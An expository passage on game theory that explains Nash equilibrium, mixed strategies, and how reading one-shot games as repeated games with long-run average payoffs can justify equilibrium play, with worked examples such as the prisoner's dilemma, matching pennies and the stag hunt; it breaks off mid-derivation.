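# Reading a One-Shot Game as a Game Repeated Day After Day: Long-Run Average Payoffs and the Case for Equilibrium Play

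## One-shot games, equilibrium and why a single play is hard to explain

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. In its simplest model, the strategic game, each player makes one choice without knowing the others' choices, and the choices together determine each player's payoff. The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Economists, political scientists and biologists all use the idea, but it is not obvious why strangers who meet only once would play an equilibrium. A common defence supposes that the players repeat the game day after day, that each cares about their long-run average payoff, and that their play settles into an equilibrium. Whether this defence works depends on what players remember and how they react to it.

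### Strategic games and best replies

A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's ranking of the action profiles, where a profile lists one action for every player. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) call a function uᵢ that represents player i's ranking a payoff function, which means that uᵢ(a) is at least as large as uᵢ(b) exactly when player i likes profile a at least as well as profile b. No player learns another's choice before making their own, but the players need not move at the same instant.

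As long as nothing is random, only the order of a player's payoffs matters. Once players compare gambles, the size of the gaps between payoffs matters too, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, though a 5 for one player still can't be compared with a 5 for another. Averaging payoffs over many days also depends on the size of these gaps.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Aumann presented in 1976, in *Lectures on Game Theory*, the police hold two prisoners without enough evidence to convict them and ask each to testify against the other. A prisoner who testifies alone goes free with extras such as a job and a new identity, while the other stays in jail under hard conditions. If both testify, both stay in jail but live well there. If neither does, both go free without the extras. In his table, Aumann labels testifying as cooperating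 with the police, whereas "cooperate" usually means staying silent and "defect" means testifying. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff available against a particular choice by the others. If the other player cooperates, the best reply is to defect, which gives 5 rather than 4. If the other player defects, the best reply is still to defect, which gives 1 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so the only equilibrium here is for both to defect, and each gets 1. They would each get 4 by cooperating, but that outcome is not what Aumann calls self-enforcing, because either player would gain by defecting.

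John Nash defined equilibrium in 1950, as a graduate student at Princeton. Holt and Roth (2004) quote his original wording in *The Nash equilibrium*. One profile of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium point is a profile that counters itself. Under Holt and Roth's plainer test, a profile is an equilibrium if no player would want to reconsider after everyone announced their strategies at once.

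### Mixed strategies

In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. Player 1, who chooses the row, wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because the loser in each would rather have shown the other side. The game has an equilibrium only if the players can randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 independently does so with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q), and player 2's is the negative of that.

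If q is above ½, player 1's best reply is p = 1, but player 2's best reply to that is q = 0, which is a contradiction. A q below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. So q must be ½, and by the same argument p must be ½. In this unique equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 0.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The proof in Aumann's lectures uses a rule that shifts each player's probability towards actions that would do better than their current mix. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some strategy profile unchanged, and at such a profile no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mixing adds no equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner who cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields 4q and defecting yields 4q + 1, so defecting is better by 1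 whatever the partner does.

### The repeated game and the minmax value

In a repeated game, or supergame, the same players play the same strategic game every day without end. The game played on any one day is the stage game. At the start of day k, each player knows the history, the list of action profiles from the first k − 1 days. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that assigns an action, possibly a random one, to every possible history. Aumann admits that it is a strong assumption that players observe all past choices, since they might see only the results of a day's play, but adds that many of the theory's conclusions still hold with less information.

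This definition makes the set of strategies enormous. The prisoner's dilemma has two pure strategies when the players meet once. Over three days, a player must plan a move for the first day, for each of the four possible histories after day one, and for each of the sixteen after day two. That makes 21 choices and 2,097,152 pure strategies. Some ignore the past, such as defecting every day, while others react to it, such as cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. Players rank the resulting streams of payoffs by their long-run average, which needs a careful definition because the average can keep oscillating.

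Players who can react can also punish, and the minmax value measures how much harm punishment can do. It is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over β of [ max over a of uᵢ(a, β) ],

where a is an action of player i and β is a possibly random choice by the others. In the prisoner's dilemma a player facing a partner who cooperates with probability q can always get 1 + 4q by defecting. The partner makes this smallest by never cooperating, so each player's minmax value is 1. In matching pennies the answer turns on randomisation. An opponent restricted to pure strategies could not hold a player below 1, since the best reply to a known coin always wins, but an opponent who tosses the coin fairly holds the player to 0. With three or more players it matters as well whether the punishers can randomise jointly. Aumann allows them to, and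 gives a game in which two players can push the third down to the minimum only by coordinating their random choices.

In both examples the equilibrium payoff of the stage game equals the minmax value, but this is not true in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with the stag hunt, in which two hunters have lost sight of each other and each must decide whether to keep chasing a deer or settle for a hare. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does. The deer is worth 2 to each hunter if both chase it, but a hunter who chases it alone gets 0. Each hunter's minmax value is 1. There is an equilibrium in which both take hares and get 1, and another in which both hunt the deer and get 2.

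### Why would strangers play an equilibrium?

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, start with a result that follows almost immediately from its assumptions. If each player maximises payoff given their beliefs, knows their own payoff function and knows what the others will choose, then every choice is a best reply to the rest and the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the last condition, which Aumann and Brandenburger call a strong assumption. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players who know nothing about one another might also reach an equilibrium by luck, but that possibility gives no reason to expect one.

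The prisoner's dilemma largely avoids this problem, because defecting is best whatever the partner does, so a player does not need to predict the partner's choice. Even there, people do not reliably defect as the theory predicts. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, ran the first experiment on such a game in January 1950 to show that equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Holt and Roth report that players in the many experiments since have often cooperated to some extent.

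In the stag hunt, chasing the deer is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above one half, and the payoffs don't determine that probability. Assuming that both hunters are rational, that each knows this, that each knows the other knows it, and so on, doesn't determine it either. One hunter can take the hare, expecting the other to do the same, while the other chases the deer, expecting the first to join in. Both expectations are defensible and both choices are rational, but the outcome is not an equilibrium.

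A single play is hard to explain even when the game has only one equilibrium. In matching pennies, player 1 may show heads because he expects heads from player 2. Player 2 might show heads because he expects tails from player 1, who might show tails because he expects tails from player 2, and so on in a circle. Every choice is a best reply to some belief about what a rational opponent might do.

Conversation before play might close the gap. Aumann describes an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement or, where the players cannot talk, as an outcome so prominent that each expects the others to go along with it. Strangers in a single play have made no agreement, and what strikes people as prominent often depends on a shared culture or past experience. Mathias Risse has also questioned whether agreements and equilibria coincide, using a game reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.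 Two players agree on a profile that gives each of them 3. If only one breaks the agreement, that player gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both break it, each gets 0. Risse argues that they may well keep to the agreement, because keeping it guarantees at least 2. The example is weaker than Risse suggests, because this reason applies only to a player who doubts the partner. A player who is confident that the partner will comply still does better by cheating.

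### Why randomise in the right proportions?

Mixed equilibrium is also puzzling because players have no incentive to mix in the proportions it requires. If player 2 shows heads half the time, player 1 expects 0 from heads, tails or any mixture of the two. Yet the equilibrium requires player 1 to mix in equal parts, since player 2 could exploit any other proportion. The same indifference holds in every mixed equilibrium, because a player would drop any action with a lower expected payoff than another in the mix.

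The proportions in a player's mix therefore depend on the other player's payoffs, not the player's own. If player 1's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, player 1 still shows heads half the time in the new equilibrium. Player 2 now shows heads less often, with probability 2/5, which keeps player 1 indifferent between heads and tails.

Caution gives a partial answer. In ordinary matching pennies the even mix is the only strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent, so a player with no idea what to expect has a good reason to use it. But this depends on the two players' interests being directly opposed. Aumann gives a game in which they are not:

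| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | ½, ⅓ | 1, 0 |

In the game's only equilibrium, player 1 plays Top with probability ¼ and player 2 plays Left with probability ⅔. Player 1's expected payoff is ⅔ and player 2's is ¼. Player 1 can guarantee the same ⅔ by playing Top with probability ⅓, and player 2 can guarantee ¼ by playing Left with probability ¾. These cautious strategies are not an equilibrium, since player 2 could then get ⅓ by switching to Right. But the equilibrium strategies don't guarantee the equilibrium payoffs. Player 1's strategy, for example, yields only ⅝ if player 2 plays Left. Aumann finds the equilibrium unconvincing as an agreement here, and it is hard to disagree, because it exposes each player to the other's mistakes without offering a higher expected payoff than the cautious strategies guarantee.

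Another response is to drop the idea that players toss coins. For Aumann and Brandenburger, each player picks a definite action, and the mixture describes what the other player believes about it. They prove that if two players know each other's payoffs, rationality and beliefs about what the other will do, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. They call the players Rowena and Colin. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that she is rational, so any action he thinks she might choose must be a best reply to her beliefs about him. The same holds for any action Rowena thinks Colin might choose.

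Players no longer have to randomise, but each has to know what the other thinks, which is at least as hard to learn as what the other will do. With three or more players, the theorem needs even stronger assumptions. To show how such knowledge could arise, Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain. They do not want to make too much of the story, but the statistics come from earlier sales, which suggests that the knowledge depends on past play.

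The two usual answers to these puzzles are that players reason their way to equilibrium and that they reach it through experience. Those who favour the first answer suppose that each player imagines being in the other's position, works out what the other will choose and replies to it. If there are several equilibria, two people who reason this way can settle on different ones, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no general justification of equilibrium exists for games played once. Experience looks more promising. Holt and Roth note that people often miss the equilibrium when they first play a game, even if they soon reach it with practice, although in other games equilibrium predicts behaviour poorly however long they play. A record of past play could give each player a well-founded belief about the others, and in matching pennies the frequency of heads over many days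 could take the place of a coin toss. But players who meet again can also respond to what was done to them, so the best choice for today may lower a player's later payoffs.

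## Three ways to read a single game as a repeated one

A game played day after day can be read in three ways, which differ in who plays and whether they react to earlier days. In the first, the same players meet every day, remember what happened and react to it. In the second, the same players meet every day but choose as if each day were a separate game. In the third, each day's players are drawn at random from large populations, so two people who meet today will probably never meet again. The table names each reading.

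| Reading | What a mixed strategy is | Can today's action affect tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive: the same players, who respond to the past | A random choice for today, which may depend on everything that has happened so far | Yes, through the other players' responses |
| Fresh-day: the same players, who treat each day as a separate game | The same random choice every day, visible in the long run as a share of days | The players act as if it cannot |
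| Population: new opponents every day, picked at random | The share of a population that takes each action | Hardly, because each person is a tiny part of the population |

### A hundred plays of the prisoner's dilemma

The difference between the reactive and fresh-day readings already came up in an experiment that Dresher and Flood ran in January 1950. They had two people play the same prisoner's dilemma with each other 100 times for pennies. The payoffs were better for player 2, who chose the column.

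| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If both players had defected every time, player 1 would have earned nothing and player 2 would have earned 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, player 1 would have earned 50 cents and player 2 a dollar. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, player 1 actually earned 40 cents and player 2 earned 65. According to Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, both cooperated in 60 of the plays and both defected in 14. Player 1 defected alone 18 times and player 2 eight times.

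Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* retells the match from the players' log of comments. Player 1 began by expecting both to defect, while player 2 saw early on that cooperation would be profitable. After about ten plays both were mostly cooperating, but player 1 resented earning less than player 2 and kept defecting from time to time. Player 2 would then defect on the next play, and once wrote "The stinker" in the log afterward. Both cooperated on every play from 83 to 98. Player 1 defected on play 99, and both defected on play 100.

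Dresher and Flood took the result as evidence against the idea that people tend to play equilibria. Flood suggested in *Some Experimental Games* (1958) that people start near an equilibrium and then try to find a better one. In a comment printed with Dresher and Flood's report, Nash objected that the two subjects had been playing "one large multimove game", in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. The experiment therefore could not test what people would do in a series of independent games.

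Nash conceded that constant defection was still the only equilibrium outcome of the hundred-play game. But he pointed out that the players would be very close to equilibrium if each cooperated until the other defected, and defected ever after. Against a partner who follows this rule, a player does best by defecting on the last play only, which gains player 1 half a penny over the whole match and player 2 a penny. Nash added that the rule could be an exact equilibrium if the players did not know when the game would end.

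The log supports Nash's objection. Player 2's retaliation and the late burst of defection make sense only if the players thought about how one play would affect the next. Still, the larger game doesn't explain everything the subjects did. Player 1's repeated defections cost both of them money, and Nash was struck by how inefficient the players had been. A single pair is also weak evidence for the objection, although later experiments support it too.

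Nash proposed a better test, in which the experimenters would rotate the players among different opponents and tell nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. Dresher and Flood did not change their interpretation. But after a 1952 conference, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, Nash and Evar Nering gave similar advice when they reported experiments on games with several players. They recommended against keeping the same group together, because its members tended to treat a run of plays as one play of a more complicated game. Roth adds that the prospect of meeting again can change behaviour even on the first day.

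Rotation makes it hard to reward or punish a particular opponent, while secrecy also prevents players from learning what opponents usually do. Not knowing this matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to anything. In the stag hunt, secrecy would leave the hunters as unsure of each other after a hundred trials as they were at the start.

Nash made an exception for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, neither player can do the other a favour without losing by it, and neither can threaten to push the other's average payoff below 0, because each can guarantee that average by flipping a fair coin. The players therefore can't use their memory of earlier rounds to bargain, and a long match can be treated as a series of separate games.

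### Aumann's steady state

Nash had raised the larger game as an objection to an experiment, and Aumann developed a theory of it in a 1959 paper and its sequel, *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960). He started from the intuition that a long sequence of plays can be in a "steady state" only if the players have no reason to move away from it. To make this precise, he modelled a steady state as an equilibrium of the supergame with long-run average payoffs. He used a demanding form of equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by deviating together.

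One of his examples shows what players can achieve by reacting. Each day, player 1 either ends the game, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, or lets player 2 decide which of them gets 6 and which gets nothing.

On a single day player 2 would keep the 6, so player 1 does better to end the game and take 2. Over many days, both can do better, averaging 3 each, if player 1 hands over the decision every day and player 2 alternates between giving the 6 away and keeping it. Player 2 has a reason to keep alternating as long as player 1 would otherwise go back to ending the game every day. If player 1 handed over the decision no matter what, player 2 would keep the 6 every time. A stationary strategy, which makes the same choice every day whatever has happened before, therefore cannot sustain this arrangement.

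Mixing also serves a different purpose in this example. In matching pennies, a player randomises to hide the next move, and a player who openly alternated between heads and tails could lose every day. In the game of turns, player 2 can announce the whole schedule in advance. Dividing the days half and half gives both players an average payoff that no single outcome provides, whether or not player 2 randomises. So the long-run frequency of an action does not show whether the player was randomising, or even wanted to be unpredictable.

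### The same players, one day at a time

In the fresh-day reading, players may use the past to predict what the others will do today, but they ignore how their own choice might affect tomorrow. Each player uses the same random device, such as a coin, again each day, and over many days the share of heads approaches the probability of heads.

Economists argued about this kind of behaviour long before game theory existed. *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium* (Streb, 2015) describes Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 analysis of two owners of mineral springs who sell the same water. Each owner produces the amount that would be most profitable if the other repeated its previous output. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 8 minus the owners' total output, which fits the profits in Streb's worked example. The best reply to an output of x is then (8 − x)/2.

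If the first owner begins alone with an output of 4, the second enters with 2. The first then cuts back to 3, the second expands to 2½, and their outputs keep moving towards 8/3 each. At those outputs, each owner is making the best reply to the other and earns about 7.1 a day. This is the equilibrium of the single game, and the owners reach it even though they consider only the current day.

They could also earn more, 8 each, if both held their output to 2. A binding contract could secure this, as Cournot recognised. Without one, an owner who raised output to 8/3 while the other stayed at 2 would earn 8.9 that day. Owners who expected to meet again might keep to 2 without a contract, for fear of how the other would respond, but that would be the reactive reading again.

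Later economists objected to the adjustment process itself. Fellner argued in 1949 that it was not rational for an owner to take the other's output as given while watching it change. If the first owner keeps producing 4, the second, still replying to the previous day's output, settles at 2. The first then earns 8 a day instead of 7.1, and the second earns 4. An owner who understands how the other learns can therefore gain by influencing the other's output. The steady outputs of 4 and 2 are not an equilibrium of the single game, because the first owner could earn 9 for one day by producing 3, but the second would respond by producing more.

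The fresh-day reading thus requires players who learn from the past but do not notice, or do not care, that the others are learning too. Streb notes a similar condition in Nash, who thought that trial and error could lead even a small number of participants to equilibrium, provided they were unaware that their choices depended on one another. People who see only their own results may meet this condition, but that is harder to believe of two rivals who watch each other every day.

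### Strangers from large populations

In the population reading, players don't have to be so short-sighted, provided there are enough of them. Nash described this reading in his 1950 doctoral thesis under the name "mass action". Long extracts from the thesis appear in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar. Nash wrote that participants need not know the full structure of the game, or be able or inclined to reason their way through it, but that they do learn from experience how well each of their own actions works.

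Nash supposed that each position in the game has its own population of people. In matching pennies, one population would be row players and the other column players, and each play would match one person picked at random from each. He also assumed that the average frequency of each action within a population is stable. Since people in different positions do not collaborate, the probability of any combination of actions is the product of their frequencies.

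Together these assumptions make a population look just like a player with a mixed strategy. If 40 per cent of column players show heads, a row player faces the same odds as against one opponent who shows heads with probability 0.4. Experience teaches people the average payoff of each action, Nash argued, and they then use only the actions with the highest average. Let sᵢ(a) be the share of population i that takes action a, and let s₋ᵢ stand for the shares in the other populations. The result is that

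sᵢ(a) > 0 only if uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) for every action b open to population i.

This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, with shares of people in place of probabilities.

In the version of matching pennies where the row player wins 2 for matching on heads, 40 per cent of column players and half of row players show heads in equilibrium. A row player then averages 0.2 from either heads or tails. If the share of column players showing heads rose to 45 per cent, a row player would average 0.35 from heads and 0.1 from tails, so row players would start to switch to heads.

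No individual has to randomise, because half of the row players can always show heads while the other half always show tails. The proportions then describe the population rather than anyone's plan, which removes much of the puzzle about why an indifferent player would randomise in exactly the right proportions. But Nash assumed that the frequencies were stable and showed only what they must be once people have learned from experience. Whether they become stable depends on how people adjust.

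Looking only at today's payoff is also more reasonable here than it was for the owners of the springs. In a population of a million, one person who changes sides moves the frequency by a millionth. The next opponent has almost certainly never met that person, so has no reason to retaliate. But this depends on anonymity. If people could look up a stranger's past choices before playing, today's action could again affect how others behave tomorrow.

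For decades hardly anyone knew of the passage. It did not appear in the article based on Nash's thesis, and when Harold Kuhn asked him why at the 1994 seminar, Nash could not remember. Kuhn thought that an editor or reviewer at the mathematics journal might have cut it. Another speaker, Jörgen Weibull, pointed out that biologists had meanwhile independently developed a similar idea. In their models, animals inherit their behaviour instead of learning it, and the payoff is the number of surviving offspring.

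### Explaining a pattern or a single event

The mass-action passage gives one of the two interpretations in Nash's thesis. The other concerns a game that people play only once, knowing its full structure. Nash asked what a rational prediction of their behaviour could be. He argued that it should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should not give anyone a reason to act differently. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition. But the stag hunt has two equilibria in pure strategies, so the uniqueness requirement fails there. Eric van Damme stressed at the seminar that Nash's argument depends on this requirement.

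*A Course in Game Theory*, the 1994 textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, draws a similar contrast between "steady state" and "deductive" interpretations. On the steady-state interpretation, a game models a regularity across similar situations. Players know from long experience how others behave, and in equilibrium none of them can do better by changing their own behaviour. On the deductive interpretation, the game is an isolated event in which each player infers the others' choices from principles of rationality. Experience helps in the stag hunt, where deduction cannot pick out one equilibrium, because hunters who have always seen others chase the deer know which equilibrium they are in.

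Osborne and Rubinstein use "steady state" differently from Aumann. They let a strategic game represent a series of plays only if there are no strategic links between the plays, so that each player cares only about today's payoff. Aumann's supergame includes those links. Steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore be an equilibrium of the supergame, because each player fears how the other would react to defection. Cooperation cannot be a steady state in Osborne and Rubinstein's sense, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the single game. An argument that switches from one meaning of "steady state" to the other is therefore invalid.

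Which model fits may depend on how the players see the situation. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, even where these differ from the physical rules. By that standard, Dresher and Flood's subjects were playing one long game, since they worried in their logs about who would defect first at the end. Rubinstein also holds that an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. For example, if both players follow Nash's rule for the prisoner's dilemma, neither ever carries out the threat to defect for good, but the threat gives each a reason to cooperate.

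Some writers on decision theory go further and find repetition even where two players meet only once. To predict an opponent, a player can work through similar but simpler games, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. A chess player does something like this when she imagines moving a bishop, sees that the move loses and chooses another. The imagined game comes first and the real one depends on it, so two players who reason this way about the prisoner's dilemma could treat the imagined games as earlier days and cooperate only with someone who had cooperated in them. The idea is informal, and a serious objection is that the players need not imagine the same earlier games and may have no incentive to do so. Partners who really meet every day share a record of what each did, but two strangers who imagine different pasts could each respond to a cooperation or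 betrayal that the other never imagined.

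## The limit of means, defined

When the same players meet every day, each of them collects an endless stream of payoffs, and any claim about what repetition leads them to do depends on how they compare one stream with another. Write x₁ for a player's payoff on day 1, x₂ for the payoff on day 2 and so on. The average over the first T days is

A_T(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T.

If this average approaches a single number L as T grows, L is the limit of means of the stream. For any margin, however small, the average then stays within that margin of L from some day on.

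*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives the example of two players in the prisoner's dilemma who both cooperate on odd days and both defect on even days. With the payoffs in Aumann's table, each player receives 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on. The average is 2½ after an even number of days and 2½ + 1.5/T after an odd number T, so the limit of means is 2½.

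Any stream that eventually repeats a cycle has a limit of means, equal to the average over one cycle. A stream with no pattern can have one too. If each day's payoff is 1 or 0 depending on that day's toss of a fair coin, the average tends to ½ with probability one.

### Averages that never settle

Some streams have no limit of means, so when Aumann defined the supergame's payoff as a limiting average in 1960, he added the words "if it exists". One stream without a limit of means pays 1 on day 1, 0 on days 2 and 3, 1 on days 4 to 7, 0 on days 8 to 15, and so on in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the one before.

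| Last day of the block | Payoff in the block | Days that have paid 1 | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 1 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 0 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 1 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each block of zeros is twice as long as the block of ones before it, so the average is exactly 1/3 whenever a block of zeros ends. If there have been z days of zeros in total when a block of ones ends, there have been 2z + 1 days of ones, so the average is (2z + 1)/(3z + 1), which tends to 2/3 as z grows.

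The average keeps swinging because each new block is longer than all the earlier days put together. If the blocks lasted 1, 2, 3, 4 days and so on, each new block would be a smaller share of the total, and the average would settle at ½. If each block were ten times as long as the last, the average would swing between about 1/11 and 10/11.

Players can produce such a stream just by counting days. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate in the blocks of ones and both defect in the blocks of zeros, each player's average swings between about 2 and 3 forever.

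### Comparing streams without a limit

One remedy is to use the lower limit, as Dargaj and Simonsen do in defining the limit-of-means payoff. The lower limit is the largest number L such that the average eventually stays above every number smaller than L. For the doubling blocks, it is 1/3. A player who uses it is cautious, counting only on a level that the average eventually falls no more than slightly below.

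The upper limit is the smallest number U such that the average eventually stays below every number larger than U. For the doubling blocks it is 2/3. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, list it among the standard ways to evaluate play in long games. The upper limit suits a player who values the highest level the average keeps returning to, however long the waits in between. The lower and upper limits are equal exactly when the ordinary limit exists.

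Both the lower and the upper limit have an awkward consequence. Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 wins every day in the blocks of ones and player 2 wins every day in the blocks of zeros. Each player's average swings between about −1/3 and 1/3. By the lower limit both players lose a third of a point a day, and by the upper limit both win a third, even though one player's gain is the other's loss every day.

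*Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) mentions another option, a Banach limit, which avoids this. It assigns a number to every bounded sequence, even one with no ordinary limit. It agrees with the ordinary limit where there is one, never assigns a negative number to a sequence without negative terms, and does not change when the first term is deleted. The value of a sum of two sequences is also the sum of their values, so if both players in matching pennies apply the same Banach limit to their averages and player 1's value is v, player 2's is −v.

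But there are many Banach limits, and they can give the doubling blocks any value from 1/3 to 2/3. Nobody can write one down explicitly, because the proof that they exist doesn't show how to construct one. A player with such preferences assigns a definite value to every stream, but the other players could not calculate it.

The last remedy compares streams in pairs rather than assigning each a value. The player prefers stream x to stream y only if the lower limit of the average difference, A_T(x) − A_T(y), is positive. This means that the average of x must exceed the average of y by at least some fixed positive margin on all but finitely many days. If the average difference tends to 0, the player is indifferent.

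| Rule | Value of the doubling blocks | What matters to the player | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 1/3 | The level below which the average does not keep falling | Yes |
| Upper limit | 2/3 | The highest level to which the average keeps returning | Yes |
| Banach limit | Some number from 1/3 to 2/3 | A value that respects addition | Yes |
| Average difference | None | A lead that lasts | No |

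A preference is complete if, for any two streams, the player either prefers one or is indifferent. Any rule that gives every stream a number is complete, since the player can compare the numbers. The average-difference rule is incomplete because it gives neither a preference nor indifference between the doubling blocks and a steady ½ a day. The average of the doubling blocks alternates between about 1/6 above ½ and about 1/6 below it.

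Treating every unranked pair as a case of indifference would not help. The rule does not rank the doubling blocks against a steady 0.4 or a steady 0.6, so the player would be indifferent between the blocks and each of these steady payoffs, yet would prefer 0.6 to 0.4.

The average-difference rule has the advantage of never conflicting with the other three. If the average of x eventually exceeds the average of y by more than some positive margin, then x also has the higher lower limit, the higher upper limit and the higher value under every Banach limit. The rule gives no ranking when a cautious player and a hopeful one might disagree.

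### When does a player gain by deviating?

In his 1976 lectures, Aumann points out that the theory of equilibrium needs only a test of whether a player gains by leaving the agreed strategies, not a payoff for every stream. He requires each player i's average payoff under the agreed strategies to converge, with probability one, to a fixed number Lᵢ, but the averages after a deviation need not converge.

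Aumann then defines two kinds of equilibrium. The strategies form an upper equilibrium if no player i has a deviation that, with positive probability, lifts i's average above Lᵢ + ε on infinitely many days, for some positive ε. They form a lower equilibrium if no player i has a deviation that, with probability one, lifts i's average above Lᵢ + ε on all but finitely many days, for some positive ε. He calls the outlook behind upper equilibrium "optimistic" and the one behind lower equilibrium "pessimistic". An optimist counts more deviations as gains, so every upper equilibrium is also a lower one.

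The converse can fail. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree to alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, which gives each an average payoff of 2½. If player 2 breaks the agreement, player 1 defects forever. If player 1 breaks it, player 2 cooperates for one day, defects for two, cooperates for four, and keeps alternating in blocks twice as long as the last, whatever player 1 does.

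Once player 1 has broken the agreement, player 1 does best by defecting every day, which yields 5 while player 2 cooperates and 1 while player 2 defects. Player 1's average then swings between about 2.33 and 3.67. A pessimist keeps the agreement because the average after a deviation would repeatedly fall below 2½, while an optimist breaks it because the average would repeatedly climb well above 2½. The strategies are therefore a lower equilibrium but not an upper one.

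If player 2 responded by defecting forever, player 1's average would fall to 1 and the agreement would satisfy both tests. Aumann proves that such a repair is always possible when players observe all past actions, so lower and upper equilibria give the same set of long-run payoffs. The choice between the tests then affects only which strategies are equilibria.

The choice of definition can matter more when players cannot see each other's actions. Lehrer, in *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions*, studies such games when players can base their strategies on correlated signals. Lower equilibria generally allow a larger set of payoffs than upper equilibria do. Equilibria based on a Banach limit and uniform equilibria both give the same set as upper equilibria. Sorin defines a uniform equilibrium as one in which, for every ε > 0, no deviation raises a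 player's average payoff by more than ε in any sufficiently long finite game.

Aumann's requirement that average payoffs converge under agreed play also excludes some arrangements that seem stable. Suppose both players cooperate together and then defect together in alternating blocks that double in length, and each would defect forever if the other left the pattern. Under Dargaj and Simonsen's definition, each player's payoff is the lower limit, 2, while a deviation would yield 1, so this is an equilibrium. Under Aumann's definitions, it is neither an upper nor a lower equilibrium, because the players' average payoffs never converge.

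### Expected and realised averages

When players randomise, the average they receive along one path of play can differ from the average they expected. Suppose the two hunters in the stag hunt watch a coin toss on the first day, then chase the deer together forever if it lands heads or take hares forever if it lands tails. Each expects an average of 1½, but the average will be either 2 or 1. Neither hunter can gain by going off alone after the toss, but Aumann's definitions still exclude the arrangement because the average does not converge to the same number on every path.

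Players who randomise afresh every day can usually ignore the distinction. Aumann proves that if a player in a zero-sum game repeats an optimal mixed strategy independently each day, then with probability one the lower limit of the player's realised average payoff is at least the value of the game (0 in matching pennies), however the opponent reacts. To prove this, he subtracts from each day's payoff its expected value given the past. The differences have mean zero and are uncorrelated from day to day, so by the strong law of large numbers their average converges to zero.

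Aumann's two tests apply to realised averages, whereas Sorin's versions of lower and upper equilibrium compare expected averages. The results can differ greatly when a deviation is a gamble on the whole future. Suppose agreed play yields ½ a day, and a player can instead take a 1 per cent chance of receiving 1 every day forever, with 0 forever otherwise. The expected average is 0.01, so the deviation is not a gain under Sorin's definitions. It is a gain under Aumann's upper test, because the realised average exceeds ½ with positive probability. Even if the chance of success were 99 per cent, the deviation would not be a gain under Aumann's lower test, which requires success with probability one. Sorin's versions are closer to the way game theory usually treats risk.

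The order in which a player takes the expectation and the limit also matters. Suppose a coin toss on the first day decides between the doubling blocks and their mirror image, which pays 0 wherever the original pays 1 and 1 wherever it pays 0. The expected payoff is ½ every day, so the lower limit of the expected average is ½. But the lower limit of the realised average is 1/3 on either path, so its expected value is also 1/3. A cautious player with a safe alternative worth 0.4 a day would therefore gamble if she took the expectation first, but refuse if she took the limit first.

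### Changes that do not affect the average

Whichever rule a player uses for averages that don't settle, some changes to a stream make no difference. Let R be the gap between a player's highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game. Suppose that streams x and y differ on some set of days, and let n(T) be the number of those days among the first T. Each altered day changes the total by at most R, so

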